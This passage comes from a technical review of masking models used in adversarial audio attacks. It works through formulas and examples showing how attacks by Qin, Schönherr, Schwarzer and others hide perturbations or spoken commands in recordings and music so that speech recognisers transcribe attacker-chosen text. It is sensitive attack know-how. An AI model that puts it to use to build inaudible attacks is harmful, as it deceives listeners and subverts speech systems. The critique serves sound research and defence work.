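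with the arctangents in radians. Qin and colleagues print the square after the last bracket, where a reader could take it to apply to the arctangent instead of the fraction. MPEG's tables settle the question. They put 8,000 Hz at 21.275 Bark, which the formula above reproduces, whereas squaring the arctangent gives about 20.6. At 1,000 Hz both versions give 8.51 Bark, so a programmer who checked only that frequency would miss the mistake.

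Let b_m be the masker's position in Bark, and let d = b(f) − b_m be the distance from the masker to the frequency f, negative for frequencies below the masker. The masker hides sounds at f up to the level

T_m(f) = P_m − 6.025 − 0.275·b_m + SF(d)

The two constants set how far the threshold lies below the masker at the masker's own frequency. MPEG writes the first as 1.525 + 4.5, which comes to the same 6.025, and Wang and colleagues print the same values. SF is the spreading function, which describes how masking falls away on each side:

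SF(d) = 27·d for d ≤ 0

SF(d) = (−27 + 0.37·max(P_m − 40, 0))·d for d > 0

At frequencies below the masker, the threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark, whatever the masker's level. At frequencies above it, the threshold also drops by 27 dB per Bark if the masker is at 40 dB or less, but drops more gradually if the masker is louder. For a 96 dB masker, the upper slope is 6.3 dB per Bark.

Finally, the procedure combines the threshold in quiet with the thresholds of all the maskers:

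θ(f) = 10·log10(10^(ATH(f)/10) + Σ 10^(T_m(f)/10))

The sum includes all the maskers in the frame. The formula converts decibels to power, adds the powers, and converts the total back to decibels, although Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive in the logarithmic domain. Two maskers that would each set the threshold at 57.1 dB at some frequency therefore set it at 60.1 dB together.

### One masker at 1,000 Hz

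Suppose a frame contains a single masker at 1,000 Hz with a level of 80 dB. Its position is 8.51 Bark, so the threshold at its own frequency is 80 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 = 71.6 dB. The upper slope is −27 + 0.37 × 40 = −12.2 dB per Bark. At 1,200 Hz, which is 1.19 Bark above the masker, the threshold is 71.6 − 12.2 × 1.19 = 57.1 dB. At 800 Hz, which is 1.37 Bark below the masker, it is 71.6 − 27 × 1.37 = 34.7 dB. The threshold in quiet is about 3 or 4 dB at these frequencies and does not noticeably change the totals.

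The masking threshold therefore drops by about 15 dB at 200 Hz above the masker and by 37 dB at 200 Hz below it. This asymmetry arises in the cochlea, where, as Painter and Spanias describe, the wave along the basilar membrane dies away quickly after its peak. High frequencies peak near the entrance, so the wave from a low tone disturbs their places on its way past, while the wave from a high tone dies away before it reaches the low-frequency places.

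MPEG model 1 uses the same constants for a tone-like masker, but its spreading function has four segments. Above the masker, the threshold falls by 17 dB over the first Bark, then by 17 − 0.15·P_m dB per Bark. Below the masker, it falls by 0.4·P_m + 6 dB over the first Bark, then by 17 dB per Bark. The model omits masking more than 8 Bark above or 3 Bark below the masker. The table compares the two functions for the 80 dB masker, without the threshold in quiet.

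| Frequency | Distance from the masker | Two-slope function | MPEG model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | −1.37 Bark | 34.7 dB | 27.4 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 71.6 dB | 71.6 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 1.19 Bark | 57.1 dB | 53.7 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | 2.69 Bark | 38.8 dB | 46.2 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.59 Bark | 15.6 dB | 36.7 dB |

Close to the masker, the simplified function sets a higher threshold than MPEG does, by 7 dB at 800 Hz. At frequencies far above the masker, its threshold is much lower, by 21 dB at 2,000 Hz. "Below the masking threshold" can therefore mean quite different things depending on which published function a researcher chose.

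### If the listener plays the recording more quietly

Setting the strongest bin to 96 dB SPL assumes very loud playback. Conversational speech reaches a listener at roughly 60 dB SPL, so playback 30 dB below the assumed level is ordinary.

At that lower level, the masker in the example arrives at 50 dB instead of 80 dB. A perturbation component at 1,200 Hz that was at the 57.1 dB threshold now arrives at 27.1 dB. The threshold at 1,200 Hz has fallen further, to 13.9 dB, because the upper slope has steepened to 27 − 0.37 × 10 = 23.3 dB per Bark. Adding the threshold in quiet raises it to 14.2 dB. The component is therefore about 13 dB above the threshold and is now predicted to be audible, although the samples and the SNR are unchanged.

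The size of this effect depends on the spreading function. With MPEG's function, the upper slope within one Bark of the masker doesn't change with level. A 1,200 Hz component at MPEG's limit ends up less than 1 dB above the threshold after the same 30 dB reduction. At 1,500 Hz, both functions put the component about 7 dB above the threshold.

Measurements suggest that the two-slope function exaggerates the effect close to the masker. *Psychoacoustics*, a handbook chapter on hearing, describes how a band of noise centred on 410 Hz masks tones at other frequencies. Near the noise, raising its level by 10 dB raised the masked threshold by about 10 dB. Between about 1,300 and 2,000 Hz, at least six Bark above the noise, the threshold rose by more than 10 dB. Because of this upward spread of masking, a quieter recording masks proportionally less at frequencies well above its loud components. The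 7 dB figure at 1,500 Hz is therefore probably a better guide to hearing than the 13 dB figure, which describes the formula that attackers use.

Assuming a high playback level is cautious with respect to the threshold in quiet. If the speech is 30 dB quieter than the formula assumes, the perturbation is too, so a component that the formula placed just under the threshold in quiet arrives about 30 dB below it. Painter and Spanias are referring to this threshold when they call the usual playback assumption conservative. When a recording is played quietly, listeners are less likely to hear δ in the silences but more likely to hear it at frequencies above a strong vowel component. Researchers who base a claim of imperceptibility on a calculated threshold should state the playback level and, ideally, repeat the calculation at several levels.

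### Adding up the energy in a critical band

Qin and colleagues compare δ with the threshold one bin at a time. For complex sounds, however, Painter and Spanias state that the energy in the whole critical band determines the threshold. A perturbation can therefore pass the check in every bin and still be audible, because the listener hears the sum of many bins. This is an inference from the formulas, and an experiment that varied only the perturbation's bandwidth would test it.

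Near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is about 156 Hz wide and holds 20 bins. If noise has the same level in each bin, its total level is 13 dB above that of a single bin. *Psychoacoustics* estimates a slightly narrower width of 132 Hz for the ear's filter at 1,000 Hz, which holds 17 bins and makes the difference 12 dB. The difference grows with frequency because the bands get wider while the bins stay the same size.

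| Centre frequency | Width of one Bark | Bins in one Bark | Excess of the total over one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 105 Hz | 13 | 11 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 156 Hz | 20 | 13 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | 700 Hz | 90 | 20 dB |

The threshold can be tested against the measurement mentioned earlier, in which an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz could hide a critical band of noise no louder than 56 dB. Suppose δ sits at the threshold in every bin from half a Bark below the worked masker to half a Bark above it. The threshold slopes away on both sides, so the total is less than 71.6 + 13 dB, but it still comes to about 81 dB. The noise would be slightly stronger than the tone that is supposed to hide it, and 25 dB above the level at which listeners began to detect it.

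MPEG's way of applying a threshold gives a much better result here. An MPEG encoder limits the total noise in a subband to the lowest threshold in that subband. In the same one-Bark band, the lowest threshold is 58.1 dB with the two-slope function and 52.6 dB with MPEG's function, and the measured 56 dB falls between them. One measurement can't validate a model, but this one suggests that the formula is reasonable for its intended use and far too generous when each bin gets its own noise allowance.

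The result of the bin-by-bin check also depends on the frame length, which is unrelated to the listener's hearing. Doubling the frame length doubles the number of bins in a band, so noise that just meets the limit in every bin can be 3 dB stronger across the band. In Model 1's 512-sample mode at the compact-disc sampling rate, bins are 86 Hz apart, so a critical band at 1,000 Hz holds fewer than two. A researcher who applies the threshold from that setting to 2,048-sample frames of speech allows about 10 dB more noise in the band.

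An attack that needs energy in only one or two bins of a band gains little from the loophole and does not come near this worst case. Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, fool speech recognisers without access to their internals by changing only the parts of a recording that it already masks. Two of their three methods raise every masked component to the threshold and leave the maskers alone. Wu and Rajan write that this keeps the change inaudible, but by the calculation above, pooled energy is most likely to make the change audible in this case. Their third method deletes the masked components instead, as an encoder might, and adds no such noise.

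Painter and Spanias report work by Joseph Hall which implies that energy-based estimates of masking may hold only if the masker is at least as wide in frequency as the sound it hides. For a wider sound, such as a noise-like perturbation hidden behind the narrow harmonics of a vowel, the calculation should also consider the envelope, which is how the strength of the sound changes from moment to moment. A steady tone has a flat envelope, and added noise makes it fluctuate.

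### Treating every masker as a tone

Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone to be safe, because noise masks more strongly than a tone of the same level. With MPEG's constants, the threshold for a noise masker lies 2.025 + 0.175·b_m dB below the masker, which is 3.5 dB at 1,000 Hz compared with 8.4 dB for a tone. Treating noise as a tone therefore lowers the threshold by about 5 dB at 1,000 Hz and 6 dB at 8,000 Hz.

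The simplified procedure also leaves out most of the energy in noisy sounds. A hissing consonant might have the same level, L, in all 20 bins of the band around 1,000 Hz. MPEG adds the bins into a noise masker of L + 13 dB and gets a threshold of L + 9.5 dB. Qin and colleagues keep only one peak and its two neighbours, a masker of L + 4.8 dB, and get a threshold of L − 3.6 dB, which is about 13 dB stricter. Contributions from neighbouring maskers narrow the gap a little. The gap is about the size of the pooling error at that frequency, so the two errors nearly cancel in noisy consonants, but the pooling error remains in vowels, where a few strong harmonics do the masking.

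Even for consonants, the threshold is strict only compared with MPEG's. A perturbation δ that fills the band at L − 3.6 dB per bin is only 3.6 dB weaker than the consonant. Painter and Spanias cite a study of wide-band noise in which the threshold was nearly 26 dB below the masking noise, although they add that noise masked by noise is the hardest case to characterise.

Even with the tone constants, the formula allows noise only 8.4 dB weaker than a tone at 1,000 Hz, whereas in the experiments that Painter and Spanias review, a tone hid noise only if the noise was at least 21 to 28 dB weaker. They point out that model 1 also assumes a smaller gap than another common rule, which subtracts 14.5 dB plus the number of the critical band, or about 23 dB at 1,000 Hz. Qin and colleagues treat all maskers as tones so that the threshold "can always mask out the noise". This is more cautious than using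 MPEG's noise constants, but it doesn't guarantee that the noise will be masked.

Ettenhofer and colleagues restored the separate tone and noise maskers, hoping that a more detailed model would make their perturbations less perceptible. The change gives an attack a more realistic estimate of where the recording can mask a sound. It also raises the threshold wherever the recording is noisy, which permits a stronger perturbation there. The perturbation may therefore be more or less audible, depending on how well the noise constants match listeners' hearing.

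### Scaling each frame or the whole recording

The formula printed by Qin and colleagues takes the maximum over the frequencies of a single frame. Read literally, it raises every frame to a peak of 96 dB, including the frames in pauses. Schönherr and colleagues scale the whole recording so that its strongest time-frequency cell is at 95 dB, which keeps quiet frames quiet. Painter and Spanias describe a third convention, for model 1, in which the encoder adds a fixed offset, 90.3 dB, determined by the file format. Under this convention, a recording that peaks at 1,000 on the 16-bit scale stays about 30 dB below one that peaks near 32,768.

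The MPEG standard may be the source of the confusion. It specifies a normalisation in which the maximum value corresponds to 96 dB, and an engineer can read "maximum" as either the largest value the format allows or the largest value in the data.

The choice between scaling the whole recording at once and scaling each frame separately matters most in the pauses. Suppose a frame's strongest bin, at 1,000 Hz, is 40 dB below the strongest bin of the recording. If the whole recording is scaled at once, the masker is at 56 dB and its upper slope is 21 dB per Bark. Three Bark higher, the threshold is the threshold in quiet, about 1.5 dB, which is 54 dB below the masker. If each frame is scaled separately, the masker is at 96 dB, its upper slope is 6.3 dB per Bark, and the threshold three Bark higher is 27 dB below the masker. Scaling by frame therefore allows a perturbation 27 dB stronger at that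 point, in the kind of passage where a listener is most likely to hear it.

Scaling by frame is stricter at frequencies that no masker reaches. It treats the quiet frame as 40 dB louder than it is, which lowers the threshold in quiet by 40 dB relative to everything in the frame. But ordinary background noise has peaks across the spectrum, so most frequencies have a masker nearby. A listener can hear faint room noise and a faint buzz at the same time, so a procedure that treats the room noise as a 96 dB sound is a poor basis for a claim about pauses. The formula also fails for a frame of digital silence, because every sample is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

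### Whose threshold it is

These formulas describe an average listener. *Psychoacoustics* reports that a person's threshold in quiet at a given frequency can be 20 dB above or below the mean and still count as normal. Thresholds are also about 2 dB lower with two ears than with one. These differences matter most in silences and at frequencies where the recording has little energy. If speech reaches the listener 30 dB below the assumed 96 dB peak and the scaling covers the whole recording, the margin is large enough to keep δ inaudible even to someone who hears 20 dB better than average.

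Masked sounds have no such margin, since their threshold moves with the masker. The range for noise hidden by a tone, 21 to 28 dB, is 7 dB wide, and Painter and Spanias report that most studies of a tone hidden by noise find a gap of −5 to 5 dB. The formula replaces each range with a single line.

Short perturbations are harder to hear than the standard thresholds imply, because those thresholds come from tones that last a good fraction of a second. For sounds shorter than about 200 milliseconds, according to *Psychoacoustics*, the level needed for detection rises by about 3 dB each time the duration halves, so a 50-millisecond burst needs about 6 dB more than a 200-millisecond one. The procedure ignores both this effect and masking by sounds just before or after the frame.

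The chance of detecting a sound rises gradually as the sound gets louder, and experimenters choose a point on that slope as the threshold. For example, they may choose the level at which a listener who must pick which of two intervals contains the sound is right 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Listeners would therefore detect a perturbation exactly at such a threshold well above chance, even if the threshold were calculated perfectly. An imperceptible perturbation has to be some way below the threshold, and the formulas don't give the size of this margin.

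## Adding temporal masking

The frequency-masking calculation uses one frame at a time. If a loud vowel stops just before a frame begins, the calculation ignores it when setting that frame's threshold, although post-masking by the vowel could hide a faint sound there. It also ignores pre-masking, the weaker effect just before a loud sound.

### How long the masking lasts

Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, put pre-masking at 20 milliseconds and describe post-masking as decaying exponentially and disappearing after 100 to 200 milliseconds. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. Painter and Spanias's range of 50 to 300 milliseconds for post-masking is consistent with both. But they give only 1 to 2 milliseconds of useful pre-masking, at least ten times less than Xu and colleagues. Pre-masking probably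 lasts 20 milliseconds at most, and engineers can probably rely on it for only 1 to 2 milliseconds.

Post-masking also depends on the level and length of the masker. According to standard textbooks on hearing, raising a masker by 10 dB raises the threshold during the masker by about 10 dB, but the threshold shortly after it by only about 3 dB. Masking fades within about 200 milliseconds regardless of the masker's level, so the threshold falls faster after a loud sound than after a moderate one. Longer maskers produce more post-masking, but studies disagree about whether this effect stops growing at masker lengths of about 50 milliseconds or continues to grow up to 200. A drum hit therefore masks less of what follows than a sustained vowel of the same level.

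### Why the early attacks left it out

Qin and colleagues use frequency masking only. They calculate a spectrum for each frame because, they explain, the masking threshold is measured in the frequency domain. Their formula has no term for neighbouring frames. It comes from the MPEG model, and an MP3 encoder handles sudden changes in loudness mainly by shortening its frames. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason they left out temporal masking. Ettenhofer and colleagues calculate their threshold once, before the attack starts, because it depends only on the original recording, and the same would be true of a temporal threshold.

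Later researchers mostly kept the frame-by-frame calculation. Ettenhofer and colleagues included only masking that occurs while the masker is present. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) also uses one MPEG threshold per frame. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs recordings to protect them from AI speech synthesis, describes both kinds of masking, but its penalty compares δ with a single threshold for each frequency. Xu and colleagues write that Schönherr's and Qin's groups exploited temporal masking, but Qin and colleagues describe only frequency masking. Readers can therefore check an attack's formula to see whether it models temporal masking.

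### Long frames and pre-echo

Audio compression has a related problem. When a decoder rebuilds a frame, the rounding error in each frequency component spreads over the whole frame. If a castanet strikes near the end of an otherwise silent frame, some of the error lands in the silence before the strike, where listeners may hear it. Engineers call this pre-echo. To limit it, an MP3 encoder switches from 1,152-sample windows to 384-sample windows, which last 9 milliseconds instead of 26 at the compact-disc sampling rate.

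Qin and colleagues use 128-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 32 milliseconds. They do not discuss pre-echo or report measuring it. The durations here and the example below are calculated from the published settings.

A frame's threshold limits how much energy δ may have at each frequency, but not when in the frame that energy may occur. Suppose the first half of a frame is silent and the second half contains a loud 1,000 Hz tone. That frame's threshold alone would allow δ to be a tone only 8.4 dB weaker that plays entirely during the silence.

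Overlapping frames rule out this extreme case. Each moment of the recording falls in four frames, and δ has to meet the threshold in all of them. The frame that ends just as the loud tone begins contains only silence, so its threshold is the threshold in quiet. But the Hann window fades out the end of every frame, so the last few milliseconds before the loud tone have very little weight in that frame.

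For example, suppose an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz starts after silence, and δ is a tone of the same frequency that fills the last 20 milliseconds of the silence. If one frame ends where the loud tone starts, the fade and the shortness of δ lower its measured level in that frame by about 32 dB, so a δ of 36 dB SPL passes the check. With other frame boundaries, the limit ranges from roughly 32 to 56 dB SPL. In silence, a 20-millisecond tone needs about 10 dB more than a long one to be heard, so a listener would start to hear δ at around 13 dB SPL. The check therefore allows a tone some 20 to 40 dB above that level, which only pre-masking could hide. If useful pre-masking lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds, most of the tone is unmasked.

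This estimate is rough because it considers only the strongest frequency bin and assumes silence before the loud tone. Real speech has background noise and softer onsets, which would both reduce the problem.

Shorter frames shorten the exposed stretch in proportion. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* gives 10 to 20 milliseconds as the typical frame length in speech processing. Schwarzer and colleagues use frames of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, and start a new one every 16 milliseconds. With their frames, the example applies to a tone of 5 milliseconds instead of 20. A critical band near 1,000 Hz also holds 5 bins instead of 20, which lowers the worst-case excess from checking δ one bin at a time by 6 dB. But the frequency resolution is coarser. The bins are 31 Hz apart, and the Hann window smears a single tone across about 125 Hz, so the calculation cannot properly separate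 the harmonics of a deep voice, which may lie 100 Hz apart.

### A model of masking before and after a sound

Schwarzer and colleagues attacked speech denoisers, which are models that remove background noise from speech. They first calculate the frequency-masking threshold θ for every frame and frequency bin, much as Qin and colleagues do. Each value of θ then produces further thresholds in the same bin of nearby frames, which shrink with the gap t in milliseconds:

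θ_post(t) = θ·exp(−0.02·t), falling to zero at 100 milliseconds

θ_pre(t) = θ·exp(−0.16·t), falling to zero after 20 milliseconds

They chose these constants by combining results from the audio-watermarking textbook that Qin and colleagues used with their own experiments. The final threshold in each cell is the largest of the candidates:

θ_final = max(θ_frame, θ_post, θ_pre)

Here θ_frame is the threshold from the frame's own sound. Each cell usually has several candidates for θ_post, one for each earlier frame close enough in time to mask it.

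At 10 milliseconds, the post-masking factor is 0.82 and the pre-masking factor is 0.20. At 50 milliseconds, the post-masking factor is 0.37 and pre-masking has ended. Their effect depends heavily on whether they multiply the decibel value or the power. Schwarzer and colleagues define θ in decibels but do not specify which quantity decays. The table shows both readings for a cell where θ is 60 dB.

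| Gap | Post-masking, decibel value decays | Post-masking, power decays | Pre-masking, decibel value decays | Pre-masking, power decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 49.1 dB | 59.1 dB | 12.1 dB | 53.1 dB |
| 20 ms | 40.2 dB | 58.3 dB | 2.4 dB | 46.1 dB |
| 50 ms | 22.1 dB | 55.7 dB | none | none |
| 90 ms | 9.9 dB | 52.2 dB | none | none |

The decibel reading is much more plausible. If the power decayed, the threshold would still be above 50 dB at 90 milliseconds and then vanish at 100. Under the decibel reading, the threshold is already low by then, so the cut-off makes little difference. This reading also matches the way post-masking depends on level. Raising θ from 60 to 70 dB raises the threshold 50 milliseconds later by 3.7 dB, from 22.1 to 25.8 dB, which is close to the textbook figure of about 3 dB. Under the power reading, the threshold would rise by 10 dB.

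If θ is read in decibels, pre-masking contributes almost nothing. Frames start 16 milliseconds apart, so if the gap is measured between frame starts, only one earlier frame is within the 20-millisecond limit. In that frame, a θ of 60 dB falls to 4.6 dB, barely above the threshold in quiet at 1,000 Hz. In practice, the extension models post-masking, which reaches six later frames.

The model does not represent masker length directly, so a click and a sustained vowel with the same θ produce the same decay. However, a click that fills only part of a frame has a lower θ.

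### More room for the perturbation

Because the final threshold is a maximum, adding temporal masking can only raise it or leave it unchanged. An attacker who adds it to an existing method can therefore use a stronger perturbation wherever the threshold rises. If the model overestimates post-masking, the perturbation becomes audible in places where the frame-by-frame threshold would have kept it inaudible.

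Taking the maximum is still more cautious than adding the contributions as powers, which is how the frequency-masking formula combines several maskers. Schwarzer and colleagues report that the maximum worked best as a limit on audibility in their experiments.

They compensate by lowering every threshold by 12 dB, because earlier listening studies had shown that people could still detect perturbations at the original thresholds. Suppose the threshold θ is 60 dB in one frame, and the frame that starts 32 milliseconds later has a threshold of 20 dB from its own sound. Post-masking raises the second threshold to 31.6 dB, and the 12 dB reduction, if applied last, lowers it to 19.6 dB. The attacker can then perturb the second frame about as much as without either change. In a steady vowel, where post-masking adds nothing, the limit is 12 dB stricter.

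For their listening study, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 16 dB and doubled the post-masking decay rate to 0.04 per millisecond. If the decay applies to the threshold in decibels, a 60 dB threshold falls to 8.1 dB after 50 milliseconds, instead of 22.1 dB. The perturbations in the listening study therefore relied much less on post-masking than those in the main experiments.

### Evidence that temporal masking helps

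Xu and colleagues first created a noise-like sound that speech recognisers transcribe as a Chinese command, then searched for music to cover it, whereas the usual procedure is to hide a perturbation in a given recording. They tried combinations of notes with different pitches, instruments, durations and positions, and kept the one whose masking threshold was closest to the spectrum of the command sound, provided that the recogniser still transcribed the command. Notes can begin only at the start of a time slot, and the researchers recommend slots of no more than 200 milliseconds, roughly the longest that post-masking lasts.

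Temporal masking enters the search only through that recommendation. The threshold comes from Qin and colleagues' frame-by-frame calculation, with the same 128-millisecond frames. When Xu and colleagues analysed the best result for one command, they found that the piano music mostly played at the same time as the important parts of the command, so ordinary frequency masking could account for the effect.

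Ten volunteers listened to the sounds twice through headphones and could adjust the volume. Without music, nobody recognised the command the first time and three people did the second time. With music, nobody recognised it either time, although a few still felt that the audio contained some information. The music also lowered the attack's average success rate on three commercial recognisers from 81.57% to 69.27%. The listening results are evidence that music makes a command harder to understand, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether people can hear the added sound or compare music chosen with and without temporal masking.

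Temporal masking also matters to a defender. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe the MPEG-1 thresholds in their defensive filter in terms of masking between frequencies. A filter that accounts only for this kind of masking would keep a faint component just after a loud sound even if no listener could hear it, so an attacker could hide a perturbation there. Setting the filter to remove more would remove some of these perturbations but could also delete useful speech.

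The most direct evidence comes from Schwarzer and colleagues, who removed temporal masking from their method and, on a single clip, had to raise the remaining threshold by 3.6 dB to get an equally damaging attack. This measures the extra room an attacker gains from the masking model, whether or not that model is right about hearing. Their listening study used only the complete method, so it cannot separate the effect of temporal masking from that of the lower thresholds. Isolating it would take a listening test comparing two equally damaging perturbations, one made with temporal masking and one without.

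## Keeping a perturbation below the threshold

The masking threshold limits the perturbation at each frame and frequency. The perturbation has to stay under all of these limits and still fool the model, and a search often fails to find one that does both. The three main ways to apply the threshold differ in which requirement they relax. Penalizing the perturbation for exceeding the threshold lets it go somewhat over the limits so that the attack can succeed. Clipping δ to the threshold keeps it within the limits, at least in principle, but weakens the attack. The earliest method, scaling the attacker's updates, does not fully ensure either requirement.

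### Scaling the updates

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. Their attack repeatedly calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the audio that moves Kaldi's output towards the target text, and takes a small step that way. Because the gradient passes through the spectrum of each frame, the attacker can weaken or block the change in any time-frequency cell.

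The attack first measures the level of the perturbation in each cell:

D = 20·log10(|S − M| / max|S|)

S is the spectrum of the original recording and M that of the altered one. It then subtracts D from the masking threshold, H:

Φ = H − D

Φ is the remaining margin below the threshold in the cell, in decibels. The printed formula sets the recording's strongest cell to 0 dB, but the thresholds are on a scale where that cell is at 95 dB, so repeating the calculation requires putting both on the same scale first.

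Next, the attack adds the allowance λ, the masking offset, to every Φ and sets negative results to zero. It rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the gradient in each cell by the result. It also multiplies the gradient by the threshold, likewise rescaled from 0 to 1, which favours cells where the recording masks more.

Suppose a cell has a threshold of 40 dB and the perturbation there is 45 dB, so Φ is −5 dB. With λ = 0, the first factor is zero and the attack stops changing that cell. With λ = 20 dB, Φ + λ is 15 dB. If the largest value of Φ + λ anywhere in the recording is 60 dB and the smallest is 0, the first factor is 0.25. If 40 dB is halfway between the lowest and highest thresholds, the second factor is 0.5, and the cell keeps changing at an eighth of full speed.

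This procedure slows the growth of δ but does not cap it, because a step can start below the limit and end above it. The attack also changes the waveform, where each sample belongs to several overlapping frames, so a change meant for one cell also affects neighbouring cells. Once a cell exceeds the limit, its factor is zero, which stops further updates but does not lower the level.

### What φ measures

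Schönherr and colleagues measure the remaining excess with φ. Their explanation has the sign the wrong way round. They add up the cells where Φ is above zero and describe these as exceeding the threshold, but by their own formula a positive Φ means that the perturbation is below it. The results show which meaning they intended. φ is highest when the attack ignores the threshold and lowest when λ is 0, as an average excess would be. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, which reuses the method, states that negative values of Φ indicate a breach. The definition that fits the results is therefore

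φ = (sum of max(D − H, 0) over all cells) / (number of cells)

Cells below the threshold count as zero. A φ of 3 dB could come from an excess of 3 dB in every cell or 30 dB in a tenth of the cells, and the second would probably be easier to hear.

The next table shows how much tightening λ weakens the attack after 500 iterations, as measured by word error rate. This rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Here the reference is the attacker's text, so a low rate means a successful attack.

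| Allowance λ | Word error rate, speech | φ, speech | φ, music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB | 3.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB | 3.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

The rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may output many words that are not in the target text, such as those of the original sentence. Even a 50 dB allowance, which hardly limits audibility, cut φ by a third, probably because the scaling still steers changes towards cells with more room and higher thresholds. At λ = 0, φ was still 3.05 dB, so this setting does not keep δ below the threshold.

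An attack with an average error rate of 138% can still succeed on some recordings. In a separate experiment, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings with target texts at random, 100 times for speech and 100 for music, and allowed up to 5,000 iterations. The number of failures ranged from two, for speech at λ = 40 dB, to nine, for music at λ = 0. But extra iterations add noise. At λ = 10 dB, going from 500 to 1,000 iterations lowered the error rate for speech from 92.69% to 76.96% but raised φ from 4.70 to 5.72 dB. They therefore recommend using a larger λ rather than running many iterations at λ = 0.

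The attack has to assign each sound of the target text to a stretch of the recording, and better timing lowered both the error rate and φ. At λ = 20 dB, dividing the recording equally gave an error rate of 64.29% and a φ of 7.04 dB. Forced alignment, a Kaldi procedure that finds the timing that best fits the recording, gave 36.43% and 5.49 dB. The allowance alone is therefore a poor predictor of how strong or audible an attack will be.

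### Penalising the excess

Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the quantity that the attacker minimises:

ℓ = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α·ℓ_θ(x, δ)

Here f is the recogniser, y is the target sentence, and ℓ_net falls as the recogniser's output approaches y. The second term is the penalty, weighted by α (alpha). For each frame it is

ℓ_θ = (1/1025)·Σ max(P_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

where P_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in bin k, θ(k) is the masking threshold, and the sum covers the 1,025 bins of a frame. Researchers call this a hinge penalty because it is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line.

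The first stage is a search for a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, and it takes 1,000 iterations with α at zero. Qin and colleagues initially limit the perturbation's largest sample to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. They check the recogniser's output every ten iterations and reduce the limit by at least a fifth whenever the output is the target sentence.

The second stage runs for another 4,000 iterations with the penalty and no limit on sample values. α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the recogniser outputs the target. Every 50 iterations, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the recogniser does not. A hundred successful iterations multiply α by about 2.5, while a hundred unsuccessful ones cut it by about a third. Checking for failure less often gives the recogniser's output more time to converge on the target.

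The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test sentences, partly because the weight on the threshold penalty falls whenever the attack stops working. The optimiser settles where reducing the excess further would raise ℓ_net by more than it lowers the penalty, which can leave δ above the threshold in some cells. Because the penalty is an average over bins, 20 dB of excess in a single bin adds as much to it as 0.02 dB in every bin. Qin and colleagues report the success rate but no equivalent of φ, so the remaining excess cannot be determined from their results.

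For numerical stability, the program subtracts powers instead of decibels, which makes the penalty less even. An excess of 3 dB doubles the power, so it adds about 1,000,000 units to the penalty where the threshold is 60 dB but only 100 where it is 20 dB. A 20 dB excess at the lower threshold adds 9,900 units, about a hundredth of what a 3 dB excess adds at the higher one. The penalty is therefore strictest where the threshold is high and very weak where it is low, although a listener would notice a 20 dB excess sooner than a 3 dB one.

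The weight has a large effect on the result. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026; not the Xu of *Disappeared Command*) compares methods that alter recordings of a person's voice so that cloning software copies it badly. One of them, AntiFake, uses a penalty to control sound quality. In a test against the voice-cloning model FreeVC, a speaker-verification system rejected 95.8% of the clones at one penalty weight and 2.8% at ten times that weight. An adaptive α avoids choosing one weight for every recording, but it also loosens the constraint on recordings that are harder to attack.

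### Clipping every cell

Schwarzer and colleagues use projected gradient descent, as attacks with an L∞ limit do, and replace the limit on sample values with the masking threshold. After each gradient step, they calculate the STFT of δ. Wherever a cell is above its threshold, they shrink it:

new value = old value × min(1, 10^((θ − P_δ)/20))

Each STFT value is a complex number with a magnitude (the strength of that frequency) and a phase (the position of the wave within its cycle). Where the perturbation exceeds the threshold, the clip reduces the magnitude to the threshold and keeps the phase. If the perturbation is at 50 dB and the threshold is 38 dB, the clip multiplies the magnitude by 10^(−12/20), or about a quarter. Cells below the threshold stay as they are. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a relative of Qin's penalty method and a one-step gradient method, but neither performed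 as well.

In a single cell, this clipping gives the nearest allowed value. For example, 3 + 4i has a magnitude of 5, so a limit of 2.5 reduces it to 1.5 + 2i, which has the same phase. But the attack stores δ as a waveform, and the cells of an STFT are not independent. Schwarzer and colleagues' frames each overlap the next by half, so the grid contains twice as many numbers as the waveform, and most grids do not match any waveform exactly. Converting the clipped grid back into sound combines frames that give different values for the samples they share, and another allowed waveform may be closer to the one before clipping. This mainly affects the attacker, whose attack may be somewhat weaker because the waveform moved further than necessary.

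### Whether the limit survives resynthesis

Because STFT frames overlap, the STFT of the rebuilt waveform can differ from the clipped grid. Some of its cells may be above the threshold again, so a listener might hear the perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues write that clipping ensures an allowed δ after each step, which is true of the clipped grid but may not be true of the rebuilt waveform.

For example, suppose δ is a steady tone at 48 dB SPL. The threshold permits it from a certain frame onwards but practically nothing in earlier frames, as might happen just before a word begins. Clipping removes the tone from the earlier frames. But the first permitted frame shares half its samples with the last forbidden one, so the rebuilt tone fades in during the forbidden frame. With Schwarzer and colleagues' frame settings and the simplest way of adding frames together, the tone in that frame is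 still at 30 dB after clipping, only 18 dB weaker than before. A second clip would lower it to 24 dB and a third to 20 dB.

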